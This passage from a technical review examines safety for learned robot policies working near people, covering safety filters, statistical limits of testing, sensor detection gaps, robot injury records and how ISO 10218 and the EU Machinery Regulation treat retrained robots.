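How a filter returns the arm to its task probably also matters. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the PACS study as a reason not to filter each action in isolation. They treat the policy's sequence of actions as a path, and their filter steers the arm back towards it after a detour. Their policy may also have coped better with unfamiliar positions because it started from a large pretrained model, whereas the sorting policy had learned from only 50 demonstrations. No one has tested both filters on the same policy and task, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

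The weakness that Römer and colleagues found appeared in some of the new results. In tasks that varied the object to pick up, the success rate fell from 49.5% to 39.0% with the filter. In some failures, the filter moved the arm off its path, and the policy then reached for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

An avoidance rate of 91.2% is good for boxes and bottles, but it means a collision in about one episode out of eleven. The researchers attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the sensors never saw, objects slipping in the gripper and artifacts of the simulator. On a real arm, they updated the barrier function 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 2 meters per second would travel 5 centimeters between updates. The function stayed positive throughout the trial they report, in which a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace.

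The sorting arm could combine the two approaches. A planner or a barrier function could route it around the bins and crates, and a reachability check could slow it for people. The reachability check would have to come last, because only it verifies that the arm can stop before a person arrives.

### Training with the filter on

A filter can protect people during training as well as afterwards. *Human-Robot Gym*, by Thumm and colleagues, keeps the filter on throughout training and runs 25 safety checks for each decision by the policy. The policies learned to reach for targets and to pick and place objects next to a moving person, but not to take an object from a person's hand or stack blocks with someone.

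The researchers attribute these failures to the difficulty of handling objects and responding to people, but the filter may also have contributed. For tasks with contact, this version slows the arm to 5 millimeters per second before it can touch anyone. At that speed, the last 10 centimeters of a handover take 20 seconds. SARA shield's energy limits would allow almost 100 times that speed for blunt contact with a hand.

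Frequent interventions still slow the work. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023), a robot arm triggered its safety filter in up to 7.5% of steps early in training and 2.5% later. At five steps a second, the later rate is one intervention every 8 seconds.

The obvious remedy is to penalize the policy for triggering the filter, but the right size of penalty is hard to find. In a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy avoided triggering the filter above all else and performed much worse on the task.

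Thumm and colleagues instead check each decision before the arm starts executing it. If the whole motion could lead to an intervention, their system either tries random alternatives until one passes or shortens the motion to the furthest point that is clear. Both methods cut interventions on the robot arm to about 0.25% of steps, or one every 80 seconds at the same step rate. Random alternatives did not reduce performance, and shortened motions reduced it slightly. A constrained RL method with a limit on the number of interventions never learned to do the task well.

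These corrections are filters added to the policy, so they do not show that the policy itself became safer. It could keep generating dangerous motions even with the filters installed.

### Does a policy learn to lean on its filter?

In the earlier CBF example, the filter reduced a speed of 0.5 meters per second towards the hand to 0.2. It would have reduced 0.3 or 0.9 to the same value. The arm would have moved in the same way and earned the same reward, so training does not teach the policy to propose a lower speed.

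Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAGE* with simulated teams of three robots that carry a load through gates and corridors. A CBF filter corrected their joint motion during training and testing. To make the policies less dependent on the filter, the researchers used a softened version for part of the learning calculation. It divides the effect of a dangerous proposal by $1 + \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is an adjustable penalty, but never reduces it to zero, so slightly dangerous and very dangerous proposals still affect training differently. The exact filter still controls what the robots do. SAGE also coordinates the separate updates of the three policies.

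| Training method | Success | Collision steps per 1,000 | Load dropped | Proposals that break a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% | Not measured |
| CBF filter | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% | 24.2% |
| SAGE with CBF filter | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% | 14.2% |

With the ordinary filter, almost a quarter of the policies' proposals broke a constraint. This fits the idea that the policies relied on the filter to correct them, although the table has no figure for policies that trained without one. SAGE reduced the share to one in seven, so its policies relied on the filter less but still relied on it to correct unsafe proposals.

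Whether a policy's reliance on its filter is dangerous depends on how good the filter is. If the filter's assumptions hold, an unsafe policy wastes time and makes people uncomfortable but cannot cause a prohibited collision. If the sensors miss a hand, the only protection left is what the policy has learned about avoiding people, and a policy always trained with a filter may have learned little. For example, the policy that Thumm and Althoff trained with a filter never had a collision with a moving arm, so it could not learn what leads to one. Engineers can measure this reliance by turning the filter off in simulation and counting how often the trained policy hits someone.

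Leaving the filter out of training does not solve the problem. The imitation policies in the PACS study were trained without one and still broke the limits more than half the time.

In the SAGE experiments, one step in 2,000 still involved a collision because the filter was imperfect. At ten steps a second, that would average one collision every 200 seconds. The filter solved its quadratic program exactly, but with a simplified model that predicts only one step ahead. Li and colleagues do not bound the model's error or claim that the robots always stay in the safe region. Adding the model's largest possible error to the safety margin would restore the guarantee, but researchers would first have to establish that error for three carriers who push and pull on the same load. The larger margin would also leave the robots less room to maneuver.

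### When stopping is not safe

Every braking filter needs a safe state, one that the robot can hold indefinitely without harming anyone. Every failsafe trajectory ends in this state, which is also the starting point of the proof by induction. The safe state is a complete stop for Thumm and Althoff's robot arms and in *Human-Robot Gym*.

Stopping a robot does not always prevent a violation, even in simple simulations. In one task in the study of interventions, a robot drives to the correct button among several. A button can become forbidden at the moment of contact, so a robot standing still on it would be breaking a rule. The researchers therefore had to leave the buttons out of the filter. A real arm could face a similar problem if it stopped in another machine's path.

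Clamping is more serious, because a hand pinned between the arm and the table stays trapped if the arm's brakes lock. Energy limits do not prevent this, because they apply to the impact. ISO/TS 15066 allows twice as much force in an impact as in clamping, so an arm that stopped at the peak of an impact just within the limit could hold the hand with up to twice the force allowed for clamping. Thumm and colleagues leave clamping to a separate reaction that would have to work alongside SARA shield.

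If the robot clamps a person, the safe response is to stop, release the pressure and then hold still. The filter has to check the release too, because it is another movement near a person. Backing away from one person's hand could push the robot's elbow into somebody else. The robot also has to detect the clamping, which a force sensor in the wrist may miss.

A held load can also make a stationary arm dangerous. If the arm stops with a heavy part above someone's forearm, the person is safe only while the gripper holds on, so an emergency stop must not cut the gripper's power. In the feeding task, the arm might stop with a fork in the person's mouth, which could hurt them if they turn their head or cough. A better failsafe trajectory would withdraw the fork slowly, if the filter could verify that the withdrawal is safe.

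Carrying an object also changes the shape that the filter has to check. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of that check, the share of episodes without a collision dropped from 91.2% to 76.7%.

Stopping safely is even harder when several carriers share a load, because no single robot can bring it to rest. If a robot stops while the person at the other end keeps walking, the load twists or slips. In the SAGE simulations, the ordinary CBF filter prevented nearly all collisions but raised the share of dropped loads from 16.0% to 37.4%. The collision count leaves out injuries from dropped loads, such as a heavy board landing on someone's foot. For this task, the safe state might be the load resting on the floor, and the robots would need the person's help to put it there.

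Freezing a walking humanoid mid-step makes it fall over, and so does cutting the power to its motors. If the center of mass of a 35-kilogram humanoid drops 0.6 meters as it falls, this releases about 206 joules, more than 400 times the 0.49-joule limit for blunt contact with a hand. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but even 1% of it would exceed the limit.

The humanoid's safe state could be a balanced stance on both feet, or a kneeling position in which it can switch off. It may need another step or two to reach either, and the filter would have to check the space that its whole body could occupy in the meantime. Standing requires power, working sensors and a working balance controller, so the robot cannot hold that stance through every fault. Li and colleagues had two humanoids carry boards and tables with a person. Their filter adjusts only how the robots move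 across the floor and turn, while a separate controller moves the body, so the filter cannot prevent a fall.

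## How much evidence a safety claim needs

Before the sorting arm may run next to a person, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough. The evidence can be a proof that the arm does no harm under certain assumptions, a failure rate estimated from tests, or a record of what happened to people around robots already in use.

Each kind of evidence has a gap. The proof behind PACS, the braking filter, assumes that the sensors locate every person and that nobody moves faster than a set limit, but it cannot show that either is true. Tests provide little evidence about untested situations. A record of use omits unreported injuries, and a new kind of robot has hardly any record.

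Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*. They accept robustness as evidence of safety only when it relates to a specific hazard. By that rule, a robot's ability to keep folding a towel while someone pulls on it does not by itself show that the robot is safe.

### What a run of clean tests shows

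Suppose every attempt has the same probability $p$ of a failure, and the attempts are independent. The probability of $n$ attempts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table converts the bound into failures per hour for an arm that sorts 514 parts an hour.

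| Attempts without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures the bound would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 49 an hour |
| 360 | 0.83% | 4 an hour |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 2 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 in about a working year |

The PACS trials included 30 filtered attempts per policy and task, and the *ContactRL* trials included 360 handovers. The true failure rate in either study could be far below the bound, or zero, but the trials alone cannot show that. A single failure would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$.

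Even these bounds are optimistic if the attempts are not independent. The 360 handovers involved only 12 people, who did 30 each. If the outcome depends mainly on how a person holds out their hand, the effective sample size is closer to 12. The share of people who would have at least one bad handover in 30 could then be as high as 22%.

### Failures per hour

Safety engineers usually state reliability per hour of operation. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades protective functions from performance level a to e. At level d, the average probability of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect anyone, for example when a stop signal never reaches the motors.

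If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. After $T$ hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore $3/T$. Demonstrating a rate of one in a million per hour by testing alone takes three million hours without a failure. One robot arm would have to run continuously for 342 years. A hundred arms would need almost three and a half years, and their software could not change during the test.

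This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because level d limits failures of the protective function, not dangerous motions by the policy. A stuck relay can hurt someone only when the robot needs to stop for them, and the filter may stop a swing at a hand before it hurts anyone. A policy therefore does not necessarily have to meet the same figure, but a few hundred trials provide far less evidence than machine safety normally requires.

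Engineers establish such low rates by calculation. A part that fails dangerously once in 100 years on average has a failure rate of 1.1 in a million per hour, slightly too high for level d. If a self-test catches 90% of those faults and stops the robot, the rate of dangerous failures falls to 0.11 in a million per hour, close to the lowest rate in level d's range. The full calculation also includes redundant parts and faults that disable several of them at once. Nobody can do this calculation for a neural network's mistakes, because they don't come from parts that fail at a known rate. A network can also make the same mistake every time it processes a similar scene.

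### Certifying the filter instead of the policy

These numbers favor leaving the policy uncertified and certifying a small, separate protective function. The argument has three premises:

1. Every command to the motors passes through the protective function.
2. The function is simple enough to analyze, and retraining the policy does not change it.
3. The function receives correct information about where people are.

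If all three hold, the policy cannot cause a prohibited collision until the protective function fails. The policy then affects whether a collision follows and how soon. But if the function fails once in a million hours, and the robot stays off after an accident until someone has repaired it, no policy can cause such accidents more than once in a million hours.

This is the best available argument for letting a learned robot work next to people. Good engineering can satisfy its first two premises. The third is much harder to satisfy because the system that locates people must itself be reliable.

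### Can the sensors find the person?

A performance level mainly describes how often faults disable a sensor, but a sensor with no faults can still miss a dark sleeve. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers, explains that the size of the smallest object a sensor can detect often depends on the object's shape and reflectivity.

Safety-rated 3D sensors are already on the market. SICK sells a camera that measures distance by the travel time of light and monitors a protective field up to 4 meters away. It is rated at performance level c, one grade below d. Motion and Mechatronics' *Robot Safety is Now 3D* reports a level d rating for Sonair's ultrasonic sensor, ADAR, with fewer than 0.15 dangerous failures per million hours. Sensory Robotics (2026) announced a certified system that slows an industrial robot as people approach and stops it when they get too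 close.

A safety-rated sensor may not be able to track fingers. DGUV calculated how far a fixed 3D zone must extend beyond the robot's reach if a person walks at 1.6 meters per second, the total response time is 0.3 seconds and the position error is 50 millimeters.

| Smallest object detected | What can enter the zone unnoticed | Reach allowance | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | Hand and forearm | 388 mm | 973 mm |
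| 70 mm | Whole arm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | Whole arm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm |

The earlier example for the sorting arm allowed 0.2 meters for reach and measurement errors together. With the 55-millimeter sensor, that allowance rises to 0.49 meters, which increases the slower arm's separation distance from 1.09 to 1.38 meters. With the 70-millimeter sensor, the separation distance rises to 1.86 meters. Either distance would keep the person away from the pile.

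DGUV adds that the current edition of ISO 13855 mentions 3D systems but does not specify how to position their detection zones. The zone has to end above the floor, or the sensor would detect the floor as an obstacle. This leaves a gap a person might crawl through.

A robot that shares a pile with a person needs a system that recognizes and tracks hands, usually through machine learning. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype that uses cameras and a learned detector to slow a cobot when a person comes near. The institute calls the safety of AI components an open issue and names false detections as a main concern. Its prototype therefore adds conventional motion detection to find people who are partly hidden or look unfamiliar, for example because they are wearing protective clothing. This addition is sensible, but a person who stands still may not trigger it.

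A detector's accuracy per image is a poor guide to its reliability. At 30 images a second, a camera takes 108,000 images an hour. If the detector misses a hand in one image out of a million, at random, it misses one about every nine hours. Such a miss is nearly harmless, because the next image arrives 33 milliseconds later, when a hand moving at 2 meters per second has traveled 7 centimeters. A gray glove that the detector misses in every image is far more dangerous, even if such gloves are so rare that the average accuracy is the same. Showing by testing that long misses occur less than once in a million hours would again take three million hours, all with people in view.

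Engineers can avoid much of this problem if the learned detector can only make the robot more cautious. A rated sensor would set the maximum speed, and the detector could only lower it. If the detector missed a hand, the robot would be no less safe than with the rated sensor alone. However, the robot would still have to keep the long separation distances in the table. The Fraunhofer IKS prototype instead uses recognition to let the robot continue at full speed when the approaching object is a driverless vehicle. If it mistook a person pushing a cart for such a vehicle, the robot might not slow down.

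### Task success and safe success

Researchers usually publish success rates, which are a poor measure of how carefully a policy moves. That care matters most when the sensors miss a hand. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what success rates omit by adding safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks, one at a tabletop and one in a kitchen. They left the tasks and the definition of success unchanged, so a robot could succeed at a task and still violate a safety rule.

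One study tested 24 policies, most of them vision-language-action models (VLAs), against eight kinds of limits. An episode counted as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, the robot moved an object it should have left alone by more than 5 millimeters, or it tilted an object by more than 15 degrees while carrying it. Each limit applied only to tasks where it made sense. For example, the tilt limit did not apply to putting a bottle into a wine rack, because that task requires tilting the bottle.

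At the tabletop, fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, yet 18% to 28% of their attempts were unsafe. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of the successful attempts broke at least one limit, and policies that succeeded more often were not safer. Among five kitchen policies tested under the same conditions, the success rate ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe attempts stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%.

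Two of the eighteen tabletop policies had RL training, and 76.4% and 78.2% of their attempts were safe. The sixteen imitation policies ranged from 71.8% to 82.0%. This comparison gives no sign that RL made policies less safe, but two policies are too few to settle the question. The scenes also contained no people, so the tests could not show whether a faster robot would endanger them.

No people were present in the tests, which also limits what the results mean for a shared workspace. Pushing a salt shaker 6 millimeters counts as unsafe, although it injures nobody. The 200-newton force limit is more relevant because it is close to the average pain threshold of 209 newtons that Behrens and colleagues measured for blunt impacts on the back of the hand. In the tabletop episodes that exceeded a force limit, the force typically stayed above it for a single control step, so a supervisor would have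 had no time to intervene. Fan and colleagues caution that the simulator may compute contact forces inaccurately. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe, which is consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 34%.

In 15 of 58 tasks, at least a fifth of even the best policy's successes were unsafe. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a limit. The problem may be how the researchers defined the task or the limit, rather than the policies.

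The same measurements can be used to improve a policy. The researchers took 607 pairs of successful attempts, each with one safe and one unsafe attempt from the same starting position, and trained a VLA to prefer the safe one. Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. This supports training safety into the policy as a second line of defense, but about one attempt in eleven was still unsafe, which is far too many for training to be the only defense.

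### Why retraining voids earlier tests

A test result applies to one version of a policy under the test conditions. After the policy is retrained, the old attempts no longer count towards $n$ unless somebody can show how little the new policy differs from the old one.

Safety rates varied across Fan and colleagues' three training runs, which used the same method but different random seeds. The seed sets the random choices made during training. In the best run, 94.5% of episodes were safe, and the other two must have averaged about 89%. Part of this gap may be chance, because the researchers tested each policy in only 200 episodes.

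Frequent updates make it hard to accumulate enough hours on any one version of a policy. Suppose a company retrains its policy every week and runs it on 1,000 robots around the clock. Each version completes 168,000 hours. If no failures occur, the upper bound on its failure rate is 18 per million hours. To lower that bound to one per million hours within the week, the company would need almost 18,000 robots.

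Repeated testing can also mislead. A policy that fails in 10% of attempts has only a 4% chance of completing 30 attempts without a failure. But if engineers retrain it up to 20 times without improving it, and stop at the first version that completes all 30 attempts, they have a 58% chance of getting such a version. Its result looks as good as a pass on the first try, so a test report should include the number of earlier versions that failed.

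The proof for a separate filter still holds after the policy is retrained, but the new policy can affect the hardware that the filter relies on. If each stop switches a relay, and the new policy triggers a stop every 8 seconds instead of every 80, the relay will wear out about ten times as fast. The calculated failure rate then no longer applies, even though the protective function has not changed.

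Even when the policy stays the same, new parts, a moved lamp or a new worker can create situations that the tests did not cover. The company then has to repeat at least the tests whose results the change could affect.

### What injury records contain

In March 2018, a 63-year-old worker in the United States entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor and then asked the operator to restart the equipment. The worker watched three robots complete two cycles and stepped into one robot's area during the third cycle. The arm came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces this account from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

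The account does not mention a learned policy, and the robot was probably repeating a programmed motion. Even so, two harmless cycles did not make the third one safe. With a learned policy, a worker could infer even less about the next cycle from watching two.

In another OSHA case, from February 2019, a worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door. The robot arm then ruptured the worker's intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. An interlock lets a machine run only while its door is closed, so this one may have worked as designed with the worker inside, a kind of accident that a performance level does not cover.

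Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified 41 deaths, and the descriptions of 24 of them mention maintenance. Most appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. Robots that learn may need people close by for similar reasons, such as resetting the task during training or finding out why a new version keeps dropping parts.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, and mobile robots mainly caused fractures of the legs and feet. The researchers recommend collision avoidance systems that detect individual extremities, but a sensor that detects only objects 55 millimeters or larger will miss a finger.

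*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the largest collection, which has 1,076 claims. Many were for minor injuries, and 85% involved at most seven days off work. Reviewers classified 75.7% of the claims as collaborative work with a robot, based on descriptions of one to three sentences. This category covered applications such as assembly, material handling and welding. The figure cannot mean that cobots caused three quarters of the injuries, since cobots made up less than 5% of new industrial robots worldwide as late as 2019. In 18.8% of all claims, the robot had no power at the time.

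The number of claims fell by 51% over the period. The researchers suggest that safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible. But they could not calculate injury rates because they had no reliable employee counts. They also expect that their total is too low, partly because some workers do not file claims.

Robot accidents are hard to find in these records. Layne had to search by keyword because the injury codes had no separate category for robots. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" contain 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024. They omit the February 2019 case, even though its title mentions a robotic arm, and they include a worker's death from natural causes.

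### Has a learned policy injured anyone?

None of these records attributes an injury to a learned policy. The closest cases are recent accidents with humanoid robots. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes a Unitree robot that kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts show at a museum. She lost four teeth. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* reports that a humanoid in Xinjiang kicked a boy in the abdomen without seriously injuring him, and that the exact cause was not established.

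A Unitree robot also gave an engineer a painful kick during a test, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). The AI-generated entry attributes the kick to a malfunction, but the robot was copying a person's movements, so it may instead have copied a kick while the engineer stood in the way. Learned controllers may have contributed to all three accidents, but establishing that would require the robots' software and logs.

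The lack of traced injuries is weak evidence of safety, because learned robots have worked few hours near people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls a humanoid designed for close work with people a milestone for the industry, and its maker unveiled it only in September 2026. If learned robots have worked $T$ hours near people, and an injury has a probability $q$ of entering the records with its cause identified, then the upper bound with no recorded case is

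$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{qT}$$

Suppose learned robots had worked 100,000 hours near people with no recorded injuries. If the records captured every injury and its cause, the upper bound on the injury rate would be one in 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of single shifts. If workers reported half of all injuries, and one report in ten identified a learned policy as the cause, $q$ would be 0.05. The records could then show no injuries even if each robot injured someone about once every ten months of single shifts.

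Better reports would raise $q$. Suresh and colleagues suggest including the robot's model number. For a robot with a learned policy, investigators would also need the policy version and a log of what the sensors detected and whether the filter intervened. To calculate a rate, they would need the number of hours that robots running that version had worked near people.

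## Standards and law for robots that learn

Nobody can certify the sorting arm's policy by testing alone, so its approval depends on an assessment of the whole installation. That assessment covers a particular task, which retraining can quickly change.

### Who approves a robot for use near people

Usually no public authority inspects an industrial robot before it starts work. The maker vouches for the robot itself. An integrator adds the gripper, table and sensors, and assesses the risks of the finished application. The employer has to operate the robot within the limits of that assessment.

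The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, follows this division. Its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO, 2025), covers the robot alone, as "partly completed machinery". The second part covers the application built around the robot.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, makes a similar division in law. On 20 January 2027, it replaces a 2006 directive (Articles 51 and 54). A bare arm has no specific application, so its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation (Article 11). The company that turns the arm into a sorting cell is legally the manufacturer of a machine, even if the cell is for its own use (Article 3(18)). That company must assess the risks, document the design, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark (Article 10).

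The manufacturer starts the risk assessment by setting the machine's limits, which include its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse (Annex III, Part B). It then identifies the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be. It must remove hazards by design where possible, then add guards or protective devices, and finally warn users about the remaining risks.

For a sorting cell, the limits might specify wooden blocks under 200 grams, one table and trained workers. Much of the later assessment depends on these details, because the blocks' shape affects the permissible contact energy, their weight affects the braking distance, and the table determines where the arm could clamp a hand.

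Manufacturers of most machines may carry out the conformity assessment themselves (Article 25(4)), so "approved" often means that a company has declared its own robot cell safe. The company keeps the documents for at least ten years in case an inspector asks for them.

### From blocks to blades

Suppose an integrator has assessed the risks of a robot cell that sorts wooden blocks. A year later, the employer wants the robot to sort craft-knife blades. An engineer records 50 demonstrations and retrains the policy overnight. The next morning, the same arm and gripper pick up blades next to the same worker.

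The maker's declaration is still correct because the arm has not changed. The integrator's assessment is also still correct for blocks, but it does not cover blades. Blades, like the craft knife in the earlier example, need much lower speeds near people's hands.

Only the employer knows about the change, and the engineer may regard it as a routine software update. With a conventional arm, someone, perhaps the integrator, would have had to write a new program, which would have been a natural time to reassess the risks.

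The Machinery Regulation deals with such changes through the concept of a substantial modification (Article 3(16)). A physical or digital change counts as one if it meets three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

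Anyone who makes a substantial modification in the course of their work takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment (Article 18). The table applies the definition to the sorting cell.

| Change after installation | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The policy takes a new path within the assessed limits | No |
| The policy tries to move faster, but a safety function caps its speed at the assessed value | No |
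| The arm sorts blades, and the employer connects a new scanner to the safety controller | Yes |
| The arm sorts blades behind a new fixed fence that needs no change to the safety controller | Probably not |
| The arm sorts blades, as the integrator planned and assessed | No |

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what is needed to remedy the new hazard, so an employer who does not recognize the hazard may not realize that the change is substantial. Employers have duties under workplace safety law even when a change is not substantial, and Article 5 lets member states set rules for protecting workers who use machines.

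An integrator could spare the employer this problem by defining the intended use broadly, such as "sorting small objects". But the integrator would then have to assess blades from the start, along with every other small object the arm might pick up.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) makes the boundary even less clear. A worker could tell the robot to sort the blades without anyone retraining it or changing its software, so this would be hard to call a modification. People will predictably give new instructions to a robot that accepts them, so it is closer to foreseeable misuse, which the integrator should have considered.

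### What changed in ISO 10218

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaced the 2011 edition. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

The new edition includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, the specification for collaborative robots, mostly in Part 2. The main standard now contains the rules for speed and separation monitoring (SSM) and for power and force limiting (PFL). ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be verified as collaborative. This is sensible, since an arm that is suitable for close work with people when it sorts blocks could be unsuitable when it sorts blades.

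The standard now divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only performance level b. Part 1 includes a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. Most robots belong to Class II, which has stricter requirements. The classification does not account for the robot's application, however, so a Class I robot fitted with a blade can still cut someone.

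The third major change made the requirements for safety functions explicit. The old edition generally required performance level d for all of them. The new one lists individual functions with a default level for each, and designers must do a more thorough risk assessment to depart from a default. For example, the default is level d for a protective stop, which a sensor can trigger, and level c for an emergency stop, which a person triggers. The higher level for protective stops is reasonable because a worker will often be too slow to press a button before the arm reaches them. The Machinery Regulation likewise treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards.

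IBF Solutions also describes a new "normal stop" function for ordinary situations such as the end of a shift. The robot has to stop safely, for instance without dropping its load.

The European versions became harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a robot that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. But they are listed under the old directive, which expires less than five months after that date. The Commission will probably have to list them again under the new Regulation for the presumption to continue.

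### What the standard leaves out

Neither the headings in Part 1 nor ISO's list of the main changes mentions artificial intelligence or learning. Several functions in Part 1 would still constrain a learned policy, including monitoring the robot's speed, limiting its stopping time and distance, and restricting the space in which it can move. These functions work the same way whether an engineer programmed the motion or a neural network generated it.

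Other parts of the standard are less suited to a robot that chooses what to pick up. Part 1 has sections on setting the payload and the tool center point, the reference point the controller uses to calculate the tool's position. An engineer can enter both values once for a fixed task. But if a robot using a learned policy picks up a 2-kilogram casting instead of a 200-gram block, or a long screwdriver instead of a short one, those values may be wrong.

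ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) address AI in a separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect people from equipment that AI controls, and using AI to help develop safety functions. A learned hand detector that stops the arm is an example of the first, and the sorting policy behind a conventional filter is an example of the second. The report offers guidance but does not set requirements. The two organizations have been working on a series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to set them.

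ISO 10218 applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public and where everyone present is a working adult. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists uses outside the standard's scope, including surgical and healthcare robots, aids for people with physical impairments, consumer products and remotely operated manipulators. The robot that put a fork into a mouth in the PACS study would therefore need a different standard if it became a product, such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. ANSI says designers can still apply the principles of ISO 10218 to robots outside its scope.

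The Machinery Regulation is broader and covers many consumer products, but it also has gaps. It excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories (Article 2(2)), so it may not protect some people who teach experimental robots. Someone who substantially modifies their own robot at home, for their own use, does not take on a manufacturer's duties (Article 18). If they retrain it to handle kitchen knives, the Regulation does not require anyone to reassess it.

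### Safety functions that learn

The European Union has stricter rules for safety functions that rely on machine learning. Annex I, Part A of its machinery regulation covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" (point 5) and similar systems built into a machine (point 6). Under Article 25(2), manufacturers of these products have to involve a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has authorized to assess them. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, confirms that third-party assessment is compulsory for these categories.

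Whether the stricter procedure applies depends on what the learned component does. A learned detector that stops the arm when it recognizes a hand could trigger the procedure, but a policy that only chooses how to sort parts does not, because it performs no safety function. The maker of a conventional light curtain can still assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements (Article 25(3)).

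This gives companies a reason to put a conventional filter around a learned policy. It may also favor the arrangement described earlier, in which a rated sensor sets the maximum speed and a learned detector can only lower it. A safety function is one whose failure could increase a risk (Article 3(4)). If the rated sensor is sufficient on its own, the manufacturer could argue that the detector is not a safety function.

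The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear because the Regulation's list of definitions does not include it. The term could be read to cover only systems that continue to learn after installation. Cristal Standards (2025), an unofficial commentary, argues that it covers any trained model, because the model's behavior evolved during training.

Annex III gives some support to the narrower reading. It refers to hazards that may arise during a machine's lifecycle as an "intended evolution" of its behavior, which suggests change after sale. But a hand detector that no longer learns can also miss a gray glove, and its errors are no easier to predict. A manufacturer that does not want to risk withdrawing its product would be wise to consult a notified body in either case.

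Annex III, section 1.2.1 sets further requirements for control systems with self-evolving behavior, and these are not limited to safety functions:

- The system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that this data is kept for a year.

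A filter can enforce the movement space by checking the arm's position. The defined task is harder to enforce, because an arm moving a blade to a bin may follow the same path as one moving a block.

The same section prohibits changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. A policy therefore may not shorten its own separation distance to increase output.

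Section 1.1.9 requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software, which should include a retrained policy. Section 1.2.1 requires them to keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years. These records would help investigators determine whether a policy contributed to an injury, but the only purpose of the section 1.2.1 log is to let authorities check compliance. Researchers calculating injury rates would need another way to get this data.

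The Regulation also covers psychological stress from working alongside a machine (section 1.3.7). Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate what it is going to do and why (section 1.1.6). An arm that keeps the legally required distance but repeatedly swings towards someone could therefore still fail to meet the requirements.

### The AI Act after its amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally listed machinery among the products that would have to meet its full rules for high-risk systems. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved machinery to another list, Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the Act's provisions now apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, mainly Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112.

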